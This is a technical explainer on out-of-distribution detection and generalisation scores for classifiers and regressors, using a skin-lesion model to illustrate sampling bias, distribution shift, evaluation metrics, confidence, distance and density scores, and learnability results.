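# Out-of-distribution and generalisation scores for classifiers and regressors, and how sampling bias misleads them

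## Samples, populations and the three questions a score may answer

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much a new input differs from a machine-learning model's training data. A generalisation score predicts how well the model will do on an input, or on a batch of inputs, before the true answers are known. Engineers want both because a model returns an answer to anything that fits its input format. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an extra check it will name a dish. Both kinds of score are computed from collected data, so this section begins with how that data is collected.

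### A model from one hospital

Suppose a university hospital builds a model that labels photographs of pigmented skin lesions as melanoma, a dangerous cancer; naevus, an ordinary mole; or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. This model is a classifier because it picks a label from a fixed list. To predict a tumour's thickness in millimetres, the hospital would need a regressor, a model that outputs a quantity. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a regressor's prediction is nearly always off by some amount, so a doctor has to decide how many tenths of a millimetre matter.

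The hospital trains the model on most of the photographs in its archive, uses some to tune settings and thresholds, and keeps the rest for testing. All of these photographs, including the test portion, are the development data. General practices and clinics across the region then adopt the program, and the lesions they photograph, with their true diagnoses, make up the production population. Strictly speaking, this population is a distribution that describes how often each kind of lesion occurs with each diagnosis.

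Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, make the same distinction for medicine. Their "study population" covers the training, validation and test sets, and their "target population" consists of the patients the model is used on after deployment. It is easy to forget that the test set belongs to the study population, because testing feels like using the model in the outside world.

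### Who gets into the sample

Give every member of the production population a tag S, which equals 1 if that member enters the development data and 0 otherwise. The selection probability, P(S=1|x), is the chance that a member with input x gets in. Sampling bias exists when some members have a better chance than others. Bayes' rule then ties the two distributions together:

P_dev(x) = P_prod(x) × P(S=1|x) / P(S=1)

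Here P_prod(x) is the frequency of x in production, P_dev(x) is its frequency in the development data, and P(S=1) is the share of the population that is selected for the development data.

The effect can be strong. Suppose the region has 100,000 people with a lesion to photograph, and 30,000 of them have a small, evenly coloured mole that a general practitioner dismisses at a glance. If the hospital's archive includes one in a thousand of these people and one in ten of the other 70,000, it holds 30 plain moles and 7,000 other lesions. Plain moles are then 30% of the production population but about 0.4% of the development data.

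Chauhan and colleagues, following earlier work by Zadrozny, separate four cases of selection. If S depends on neither the input x nor the true answer y, the sample is unbiased. If S depends on x alone, as with the plain moles, the archive has the wrong mix of lesions but the right mix of diagnoses for any given appearance. If S depends on y alone, as when the archivist keeps every melanoma and one mole in ten, the archive has the wrong mix of diagnoses. In the fourth case, S depends on both x and y. For example, a doctor may refer a harmless-looking lesion because the patient's sister had melanoma, which the photograph doesn't show. Correcting for that selection requires the family history as well as the photograph.

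A biased sample may also leave out some kinds of case entirely. The definition in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) allows this, because it requires only that whatever can occur in the biased sample can also occur in the true distribution. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) instead assumes that every selection probability is above zero. Thirty plain moles in an archive provide a little to learn from, but a kind of tumour with a selection probability of zero never appears there.

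Real collections of skin images are unrepresentative in ways that their records only partly show. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, identified 35 public datasets. More than 70% of the contributors came from North America, Europe or Oceania, and only three datasets explicitly included skin-tone annotations. For the other 32, the records don't show how the chance of selection varied with skin tone.

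### What can shift

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and true answer, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the plain moles are far more common in general practice than in the archive, but they are just as harmless in both. Selection on x alone produces covariate shift even if nothing in the world changes, which is why Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list sampling bias among its causes, along with faulty sensors and bad weather. Chauhan and colleagues note that under sampling bias the target population contains the study population, whereas work on covariate shift usually assumes two different domains.

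Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the model's classes. For example, a patient may have a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is not among the hospital's three labels, so any label the model returns will be wrong. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system in the clinic may give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input when deferral would be safer. Sampling bias can cause this shift too, if the class was always present in the population but no cases of it reached the archive.

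The relation between input and answer, p(y|x), can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* recounts how pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read skin tumours 20 years after the original diagnosis, without knowing what it had been. They classified about a third of the former naevi, which were atypical, as melanomas. *Not Your Mother’s Melanoma* reports that in such re-readings some pathologists reversed their own diagnosis of the same slide. A model trained on the old labels would be wrong by the new standard, and no measure of how unusual a slide looks could reveal the error.

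Class frequencies can also change. A specialist clinic sees a larger share of melanomas than a general practice does, though a melanoma looks the same in both. This is label shift, in which p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. It is easy to confuse with covariate shift, but here p(y|x) also differs, because an ambiguous photograph is more likely to show a melanoma if it comes from the clinic.

The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Hodge and colleagues classify a changed relation as semantic shift, while Yang and colleagues use "semantic" and "label" shift almost interchangeably. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes. Both can occur together, as in a clinic with a new camera and an unlisted disease.

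Researchers disagree about which shifts a score should flag. Yang and colleagues argue that in most tasks a model should handle covariate shift, and that detection should focus on new classes. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to reject any input that departs from its training distribution.

### Scores, thresholds and two summary figures

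A score assigns one number to each input, and an engineer compares that number with a threshold (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). If scores are higher for less normal inputs, the program flags every input above the threshold. Engineers usually choose a threshold that flags 5% of development inputs. Yang and colleagues instead give normal inputs high scores, so the direction is worth checking before comparing two papers.

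This example uses ten inputs with invented scores. A tester has already labelled each input as ordinary (one of the three listed kinds of lesion) or as an outlier.

| Input | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental photograph of a carpet | outlier | 92 |
| Tattoo | outlier | 85 |
| Mole under thick hair | ordinary | 71 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | outlier | 64 |
| Very large keratosis | ordinary | 50 |
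| Insect bite | outlier | 43 |
| Melanoma | ordinary | 35 |
| Mole | ordinary | 28 |
| Keratosis | ordinary | 20 |
| Mole | ordinary | 12 |

A threshold of 60 catches three of the four outliers and wrongly flags one ordinary lesion, the mole under hair. Raising the threshold to 75 avoids flagging the mole but misses the carcinoma, and any other threshold also involves a trade-off between false flags and missed outliers.

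The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Four outliers and six ordinary inputs make 24 pairs. The carpet and the tattoo each score higher than all six ordinary inputs, the carcinoma scores higher than five, and the insect bite scores higher than four. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

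FPR95 is the share of outliers that the program accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. Accepting five of the six ordinary inputs in this table would be only 83%, so the threshold has to accept all six, which puts it at 71. At that threshold the program also accepts two of the four outliers, the carcinoma and the insect bite, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which confuses people who think of an alarm as the positive result. Yang and colleagues count ordinary inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier that the program accepts as ordinary.

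A clinic's workload depends on how rare outliers are, which doesn't affect either figure. If 10 of 10,000 photographs are outliers and the threshold flags 5% of the ordinary ones, staff will look through about 500 false alarms to find at most ten outliers, even if the score has an excellent AUROC.

### Three questions behind one number

Statisticians looked for outliers long before the term OOD detection existed, and the older task is simpler in one respect. The analyst has the whole dataset and looks for members that differ markedly from the rest, for instance to remove images of shoes and carpets from the hospital's archive. Yang and colleagues note that the majority of the observations then defines what is normal, and that the data are not split into training and test sets. OOD detection compares inputs that arrive later with a distribution that somebody has to specify. Li and colleagues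 add that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift. For example, a melanoma without pigment may be an outlier in the archive even though it belongs there.

Once inputs arrive from outside, calling an input "unlike" requires saying what it is unlike. A doctor who sees a high score may take it to mean that the input is unlike the development sample, that it is unlike the production population, or that the model will be wrong about it.

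Suppose a woman of 24 shows her general practitioner a small, round, evenly brown mole. Her photograph is unlike the development sample, because only 30 of the archive's 7,030 pictures show moles like hers. Such moles are common in the production population, where nearly one person in three has one. Suppose also that the model correctly returns "naevus", because the mole has none of the ragged edges and mixed colours that mark the melanomas in the archive. A high out-of-distribution score would correctly indicate that the photograph is unusual in the archive, but it would be misleading as a sign that the photograph is unusual in production or that the model is wrong.

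People easily confuse the question about the sample with the question about the population. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, describe the task as determining whether an input belongs to "the population distribution of the training/evaluation data". For the hospital's archive, that population is the people whom doctors chose to refer, which includes few people like the young woman. The two questions would be the same if the development data were independent random draws from the production population, and Hodge and colleagues observe that developers often assume this.

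Even then, whether the model will be wrong is a separate question. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. Retraining the model changes its scope but not the training distribution. Some strange inputs, like the plain mole, get correct answers, and some familiar ones, like a melanoma that resembles the moles in the archive, get wrong answers. Strangeness guarantees an error only when the input belongs to a class the model has no label for. Guérin and colleagues also object, with some justification, that the boundary of "in distribution" is vague. If a photograph is gradually brightened, nobody can say at which step it leaves the training distribution, but the model's label is still either right or wrong at each step, provided the lesion has a definite diagnosis.

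Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw a similar three-way distinction from aviation safety between the conditions for which engineers designed a system, the distribution of its training data, and the inputs that the model gets right. Their design conditions are a written specification without frequencies, so they only roughly match a production population. Still, their example shows that development data can include cases outside what the model will meet. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 runway images in a public training set fell within the landing conditions they had specified.

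The right response depends on which question has been answered. If a kind of lesion is rare in the archive, the hospital should collect more photographs of it. If a picture is unlike anything in production, such as the carpet, it should be retaken. If the prediction is probably wrong, the case should go to a dermatologist. A retake or a referral would be wasted effort for the young woman, but the hospital would benefit from asking for a copy of her picture.

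## Scores for classifiers: confidence, distance between features, and density

An image classifier reduces a photograph to several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and then combines them into one number per class, called a logit. The hospital's lesion model has three labels and returns the one with the largest logit. Most OOD scores for classifiers are functions of the logits or the features. Researchers call these scores post-hoc because an engineer can compute them after training without changing the network. A density score takes more work because it requires training a second model to estimate how often each kind of input occurs.

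### Confidence

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k for input x, then

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the top class gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. This is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a simple baseline for spotting outliers. A low value suggests that the input may be an outlier. The table below uses 1 minus this probability, so that less familiar inputs get higher scores.

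Entropy takes the other classes into account as well:

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x)

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. For this photograph it is 0.27, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

Both scores ignore the overall level of the logits. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the factor cancels in the division, so a photograph with logits 8, 5 and 4 also gets 0.94. The maximum logit keeps the level. So does energy, which Weitang Liu and colleagues brought into OOD detection in 2020:

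E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

| Score (higher = less alike) | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 8, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax probability | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Negative maximum logit | −4 | −8 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −8.07 |

The first photograph is more unusual by both energy and maximum logit. The two scores nearly agree because the largest exponential dominates the sum, and they differ by at most log K.

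People usually trust the level of the logits because logits are weighted sums of features. A clear melanoma contains many of the patterns that the network uses, so it tends to produce large logits, while a blank wall contains few. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the standard loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities and so doesn't directly favour one level over another.

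### Distance between features

The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. The engineer runs the training images through the network, records the features e(x) from the last layer before the logits, and computes their mean μ_c for each class c. She also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. For a new input the score is

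M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 25 and 1, an input 5 units from the class mean along the first feature scores 5²/25 = 1, while an input 5 units away along the second scores 5²/1 = 25.

With hundreds of features, small errors in the estimated covariance can become large ones after inversion. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses a standard remedy called shrinkage, which blends the estimate Σ̂ with a plain multiple of the identity matrix I:

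Σ = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / D) I

Here D is the number of features, tr Σ̂ / D is their average variance, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 every direction counts equally, and the score is ordinary squared distance up to a constant.

To compute the k-nearest-neighbour score, the engineer stores the features of all training images, usually scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from the new input's features to the k-th closest of them. The score needs no class means. It also suits a class that falls into several clumps, such as moles on the face and moles on the sole of the foot, whereas the Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single elliptical cloud. The choice of k matters if the archive contains mistakes, because with k = 1 a single stray photograph of a carpet would make every similar carpet look ordinary.

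### What a classifier has no reason to learn

A logit score is high when the network's outputs do not clearly favour one label. A feature score is high when an input's features lie far from those of the training images. Either score can be high for an input from the training distribution, and both can be low for an input from another one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position*, an ICML paper, that such scores measure the wrong thing and that there is no simple fix. The tests below come from the extended version of the paper.

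In the clearest case, Li and colleagues trained a network on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network reached an accuracy of 95%. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs. Using logits instead doesn't solve this, because the network computes them from the same features. In a similar test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

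Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to test how much a better distance measure could help. Using networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the features of ImageNet pictures from those of outliers. Ordinary OOD scores are built without examples of the outliers, so the oracle had a large advantage. It still made errors on the harder outlier sets. On ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures show objects from outside the 1,000 classes, its error (1 − AUROC) was over 5% even with the largest network they tried, ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale data.

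Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their oracle was limited to a flat boundary in feature space, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining cases. But a score would have to find that boundary without using any examples of the outliers, so their claim still holds in practice.

Features that are irrelevant to the particular outliers are a second source of error. When Li and colleagues used knowledge of the outliers to keep only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions changed from one outlier set to the next, so an engineer who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't tell which directions to keep. For example, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting pictures of textures and of wild species.

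Logit scores also fail on ordinary inputs that are ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, each with its own ImageNet label, so the network rightly divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several valid labels, and logit scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite mistake occurs when the network is confident about an outlier. Its predictions on pictures of striped surfaces were so confident that every logit score they tried performed about as well as chance.

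Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two in three outliers. Maximum logit, entropy and energy also averaged over 60%. The rate varied widely between combinations of network, score and outlier set, with one accepting 31% of outliers and another 86%.

Language models showed the same weakness. BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. Accepting these pairs is not clearly a mistake, because they have the same three labels as BART's training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral), and many designers would want an answer rather than a rejection. BART also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset.

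### Attempted repairs

Some researchers hoped to separate doubt about an ambiguous picture from doubt that comes from lack of data. Suppose several networks, trained separately, each give two classes a probability of one half. They agree that the picture is ambiguous, and this is aleatoric uncertainty. If half of them are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the average prediction is the same, but now the uncertainty is epistemic, because it concerns which network is right. With Θ for the network's uncertain parameters, the entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into the two parts:

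H(E[p(y|x,Θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x,Θ))] + I(Y;Θ)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second is the mutual information between label and parameters, which is the epistemic part. It seems a natural OOD score because the networks' predictions should differ most on inputs far from their training data.

Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited ordinary data it would vanish, because the parameters would be known exactly, yet outliers would still exist. When they trained the last layer of a network on growing numbers of aeroplane, dog and truck images, outlier detection got worse as the uncertainty shrank. But they tested only a linear layer on fixed features, whose parameters enough data can determine completely. Large networks might agree on every ordinary image and still disagree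 on others, and more ordinary data wouldn't remove that disagreement. The objection is therefore strong against defining outliers by their epistemic uncertainty, but weaker as a prediction that every ensemble will get worse at detecting them with more data.

Another fix, outlier exposure, adds known outliers to the training set. The loss becomes the usual cross-entropy on ordinary images plus a weighted term that pushes the network towards equal class probabilities on the outliers. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new outlier sets but not of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from natural photographs. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by over 10 points. This makes it a poor choice for a hospital whose clinics use different cameras, since the model would become worse at classifying lesions it should recognise.

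One could instead give the network an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the ordinary classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network also assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it couldn't reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score helped detect textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other outlier sets. Using larger networks helped more consistently, but the gains were slow as network size increased.

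### Density, and the ratio it leaves out

A generative model trained on ordinary images can estimate p(x), the probability density of an input. The obvious score is −log p(x), which is high for rare inputs. Normalising flows make the calculation possible. A flow is a reversible network that turns random noise z into an image x, and the density of the image follows from the density p_0 of the noise:

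log p(x) = log p_0(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The second term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around the image.

This score can do worse than chance. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The AUROC was 0.105, so in about nine comparisons out of ten the flow scored the house number as less unusual than a picture from CIFAR-10. The flow gave the highest likelihoods to simple images with constant backgrounds. Some researchers blame the failure on errors in the estimated density, while others say the likelihood depends mostly on fine pixel patterns that many kinds of photograph share.

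Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which would hold even for a perfect density. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is an outlier:

P(OOD|x) / P(ordinary|x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x|OOD) / p(x)]

Here π is the share of outliers among incoming inputs, and p(x) is the density of ordinary inputs. The odds depend on a ratio, and p(x) is only its denominator.

Their example has a single measurement. Ordinary values follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow N(2,1). Dividing the two densities gives

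p(x|OOD) / p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

so an input is more likely to be an outlier the further to the right it lies. The value −3 has a density of 0.004 under the ordinary distribution, and a density score flags it before the value 2, whose density is 0.054. Yet the ratio is about 1/3,000 at −3 and 7.4 at 2. The value −3 is almost certainly an unusual ordinary input, while 2 is in the middle of the outliers.

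The AUROC, which can be calculated exactly, is 0.92 for the ratio and 0.86 for the true density. A density model with the wrong mean can do better than the true one. If its mean moves far to the left, its score rises steadily with x and ranks the inputs exactly as the ratio does. Li and colleagues observe that the best model for detection in this family has its mean at minus infinity, so it fits the ordinary data infinitely badly. They found a similar conflict in real features. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of ImageNet features with the identity matrix, the density model fitted ordinary images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

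A density score can still be useful. If outliers were equally likely to come from N(2,1) and N(−2,1), the ratio would rise with distance from zero in either direction, and density would rank inputs correctly. Density also ranks inputs correctly if outliers are spread evenly over the whole space, because p(x|OOD) is then constant. Anyone who uses a density score in effect makes an assumption like this about the outliers.

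"Spread evenly" depends on how one measures, however. Suppose the lesions in an archive have diameters spread evenly between 1 and 10 millimetres. Every diameter has the same density, so no size counts as unusual. If the archive instead records the square of the diameter, which is proportional to the area of a round lesion, the values run from 1 to 100 and are further apart for large lesions. The density at 10 millimetres is then a tenth of the density at 1 millimetre, so large lesions look unusual even though the lesions are the same. The ratio is unaffected because the change multiplies both of its densities by the same factor, which cancels.

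The level of detail a model captures raises the same problem. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that records the frequency of each breed will typically give any dog a density about 100 times lower than any cat's. These densities correctly reflect how common each breed is, but they don't help identify animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

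Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as a principled score rather than a fix for density models. The ratio is difficult to use in practice because its numerator requires a stand-in for the outlier distribution, and the choice of stand-in limits how good the score can be.

### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning to study whether any method could manage without such a choice. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The algorithm learns from ordinary examples only. Detection counts as learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule, at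 a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of ordinary and outlier distributions under consideration.

If every combination is allowed, no algorithm can do this except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap. Write the error of a rule h as

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where α is the share of outliers, R_in is the error on ordinary inputs and R_out the error on outliers. Ignore for a moment which class an ordinary input belongs to. A rule that accepts everything makes R_in zero, and a rule that rejects everything makes R_out zero. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible mixed error equals the same mixture of the two lowest separate errors, which here is zero. When ordinary inputs and outliers overlap, no single rule achieves that.

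For the normal distributions above, the best rule flags everything above 1 if half of the inputs are outliers, but only values above 3.3 if one in a hundred is. The ordinary training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose between these thresholds.

Fang and colleagues show that even when the ordinary and outlier distributions don't overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 settings each, so there are too many possible images for the guarantee to be of much practical use. The results are better when the designer can narrow the problem down. If there are finitely many ordinary distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule is nearly the best both on ordinary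 inputs and on all the outlier distributions. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. They let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution, instead of requiring one limit for all distributions. Detection still isn't always learnable when ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap, because outliers may be arbitrarily close to ordinary inputs and no finite sample is enough to locate the border. But if every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from every ordinary input, the algorithm can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the ordinary region. Detection is also learnable without a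 fixed gap if either the ordinary or the outlier density is smooth enough.

The rule for a fixed gap is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. This helps to explain why distance scores often work on outliers that look nothing like the training data. But the guarantee holds only if there is a gap in the space where the engineer measures distance. Photographs of dogs may be far from photographs of cats, but the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks mapped both to the same region of feature space.

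### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

Research on density scores has meanwhile moved away from raw likelihood, partly for a geometric reason. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all draws lie about 55 from it, the square root of 3,072. "Typicality" tests therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Li and colleagues reply that this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another, the choice of what to measure. The origin is atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but typical if one measures the average of the coordinates.

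Signal in the Noise, the method of Bomatter and colleagues, runs a flow backwards, from the image to the noise that would have produced it, and doesn't use the likelihood. If the image is ordinary and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 numbers in the noise should look like independent draws from N(0,1). A single image therefore gives thousands of observations, enough for a statistical test.

The method computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted numbers with the bell curve they should follow, and it is large if their mean, spread or shape is wrong. The second statistic measures patterns across the noise. It is the standard deviation of the noise's power across frequencies divided by the mean power, which is about 1 for pure noise and higher if some frequencies dominate, as in a checkerboard. The method then replaces each statistic with its rank among ordinary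 calibration images, scaled from 0 to 1, and uses the larger rank as the score. An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using ordinary images alone, but the rate holds only for images like those in the calibration set.

Bomatter and colleagues compared the scores on three collections, including the celebrity portraits of CelebA. These are their AUROC figures:

| Ordinary images | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
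|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The method does much better than likelihood where likelihood fails, but an AUROC of 0.671 for detecting faces among pictures of animals and vehicles is still weak. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images it averaged 0.85, against 0.59 for likelihood, but it scored only 0.60 when the damage was a contrast change. It also flagged ordinary pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the flow left visible traces of the background in the noise. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the results don't show how the method would handle a full-sized clinical photograph.

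Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. The test measures whether the noise is atypical in two chosen respects, and an outlier's noise may be typical in both. Even a perfect flow guarantees only that ordinary images as a group map to normal noise, so an outlier may map to normal noise too.

### The best scores in 2026

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of post-hoc scores. It tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images with different recipes. The scores included hybrids, such as one that clips unusually large features before computing energy. No single score was best across the eight outlier sets, because the ranking depended on the training recipe.

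Krumpl and colleagues also found that outlier detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the 76% reached by the standard training recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), then declined slightly. This contradicts the common belief that a more accurate classifier detects outliers better. Recipes that blend pairs of training images, for instance, raise accuracy but push the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ordinary inputs and outliers overlap more. Detection declined most for scores based on the network's outputs and less for those based on the geometry of its features. An engineer who retrains a classifier should therefore test its OOD score again, even if accuracy has gone up.

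Larger networks and more training data have improved detection more than new scoring formulas have. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 80% for the maximum logit with ResNet-50 and 45% with ViT-G/14. They add that some of the strongest networks had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, so the outliers weren't entirely new to them. The best of six scores did not match the oracle for any of the 12 networks in their scaling test.

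Balachandran's preprint of July 2026 is the most direct reply to Li and colleagues so far, and it partly supports them. In 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents, a linear classifier that had seen the outliers separated them from ordinary data with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no score fitted only on ordinary data matched it. These tests used signals obtained by disturbing parts of the network, and an elaborate score built on those signals did no better overall than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

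But Balachandran also traces one failure to the test itself. On a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Office memos served as the outliers, but the network had been trained on them, and they were still in the data that defined "ordinary". After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911 and the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937. An AUROC near or below 0.5 can therefore come from a faulty benchmark as well as from a poor score. The dog experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its network was trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

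## Scores for regressors: prediction spread and distance to the training data

A regressor that predicts a tumour's thickness from a photograph returns a single number, such as 1.4 millimetres, with no class probabilities to show whether another answer was almost as likely. The number also doesn't show whether the photograph resembles thousands in the archive or none. Lu and Ishwaran (2025) observe in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* that far fewer OOD methods exist for models that predict continuous values than for models that predict classes.

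For comparison with their own method, they tried a stand-in for the maximum softmax probability:

C(x) = 1 / (1 + |f(x) − ȳ|)

Here f(x) is the prediction and ȳ is the mean answer in the training data, and a low score counts as suspicious. The formula measures how unusual the prediction is rather than how unusual the input is. A very thick tumour would look suspicious even if the prediction were exactly right, and a photograph of a carpet would pass if the model predicted an average thickness for it. In Lu and Ishwaran's first simulation, this score generally did worse than the distance to the nearest training examples.

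Engineers mostly rely on two other kinds of score. One measures how much several predictions for the same input differ, and the other measures how far the input lies from the training data.

### Spread among predictions

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains M networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their mean serves as the prediction and their variance as the OOD score:

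μ(x) = (1/M) Σ_m f_m(x)

v(x) = (1/M) Σ_m (f_m(x) − μ(x))²

Suppose five networks predict thicknesses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 millimetres for one photograph. The mean is 1.1 millimetres and the variance is 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.14 millimetres. For a second photograph, they predict 0.4, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1 and 3.0 millimetres. The mean is 1.6 millimetres and the standard deviation is 0.90, so the second photograph gets a much higher score.

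Some networks also output an estimate σ_m²(x) of the noise in the answer. The total variance of the prediction is then

(1/M) Σ_m σ_m²(x) + v(x)

This is the regression version of the entropy split for classifiers. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second, v(x), is the epistemic part. As an OOD score, v(x) can miss inputs unlike the training data because nothing in training makes the networks' predictions differ there. The networks share the same data and design, so they may all extend the same wrong trend. Lu and Ishwaran found that ensemble variance was not enough to detect small shifts reliably.

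A Gaussian process gets its variance from a formula instead of from repeated training. It assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, and a function k(a,b), the kernel, states how strongly the answers at a and b should agree. The variance at a new input x is

Var[f(x)] = k(x,x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

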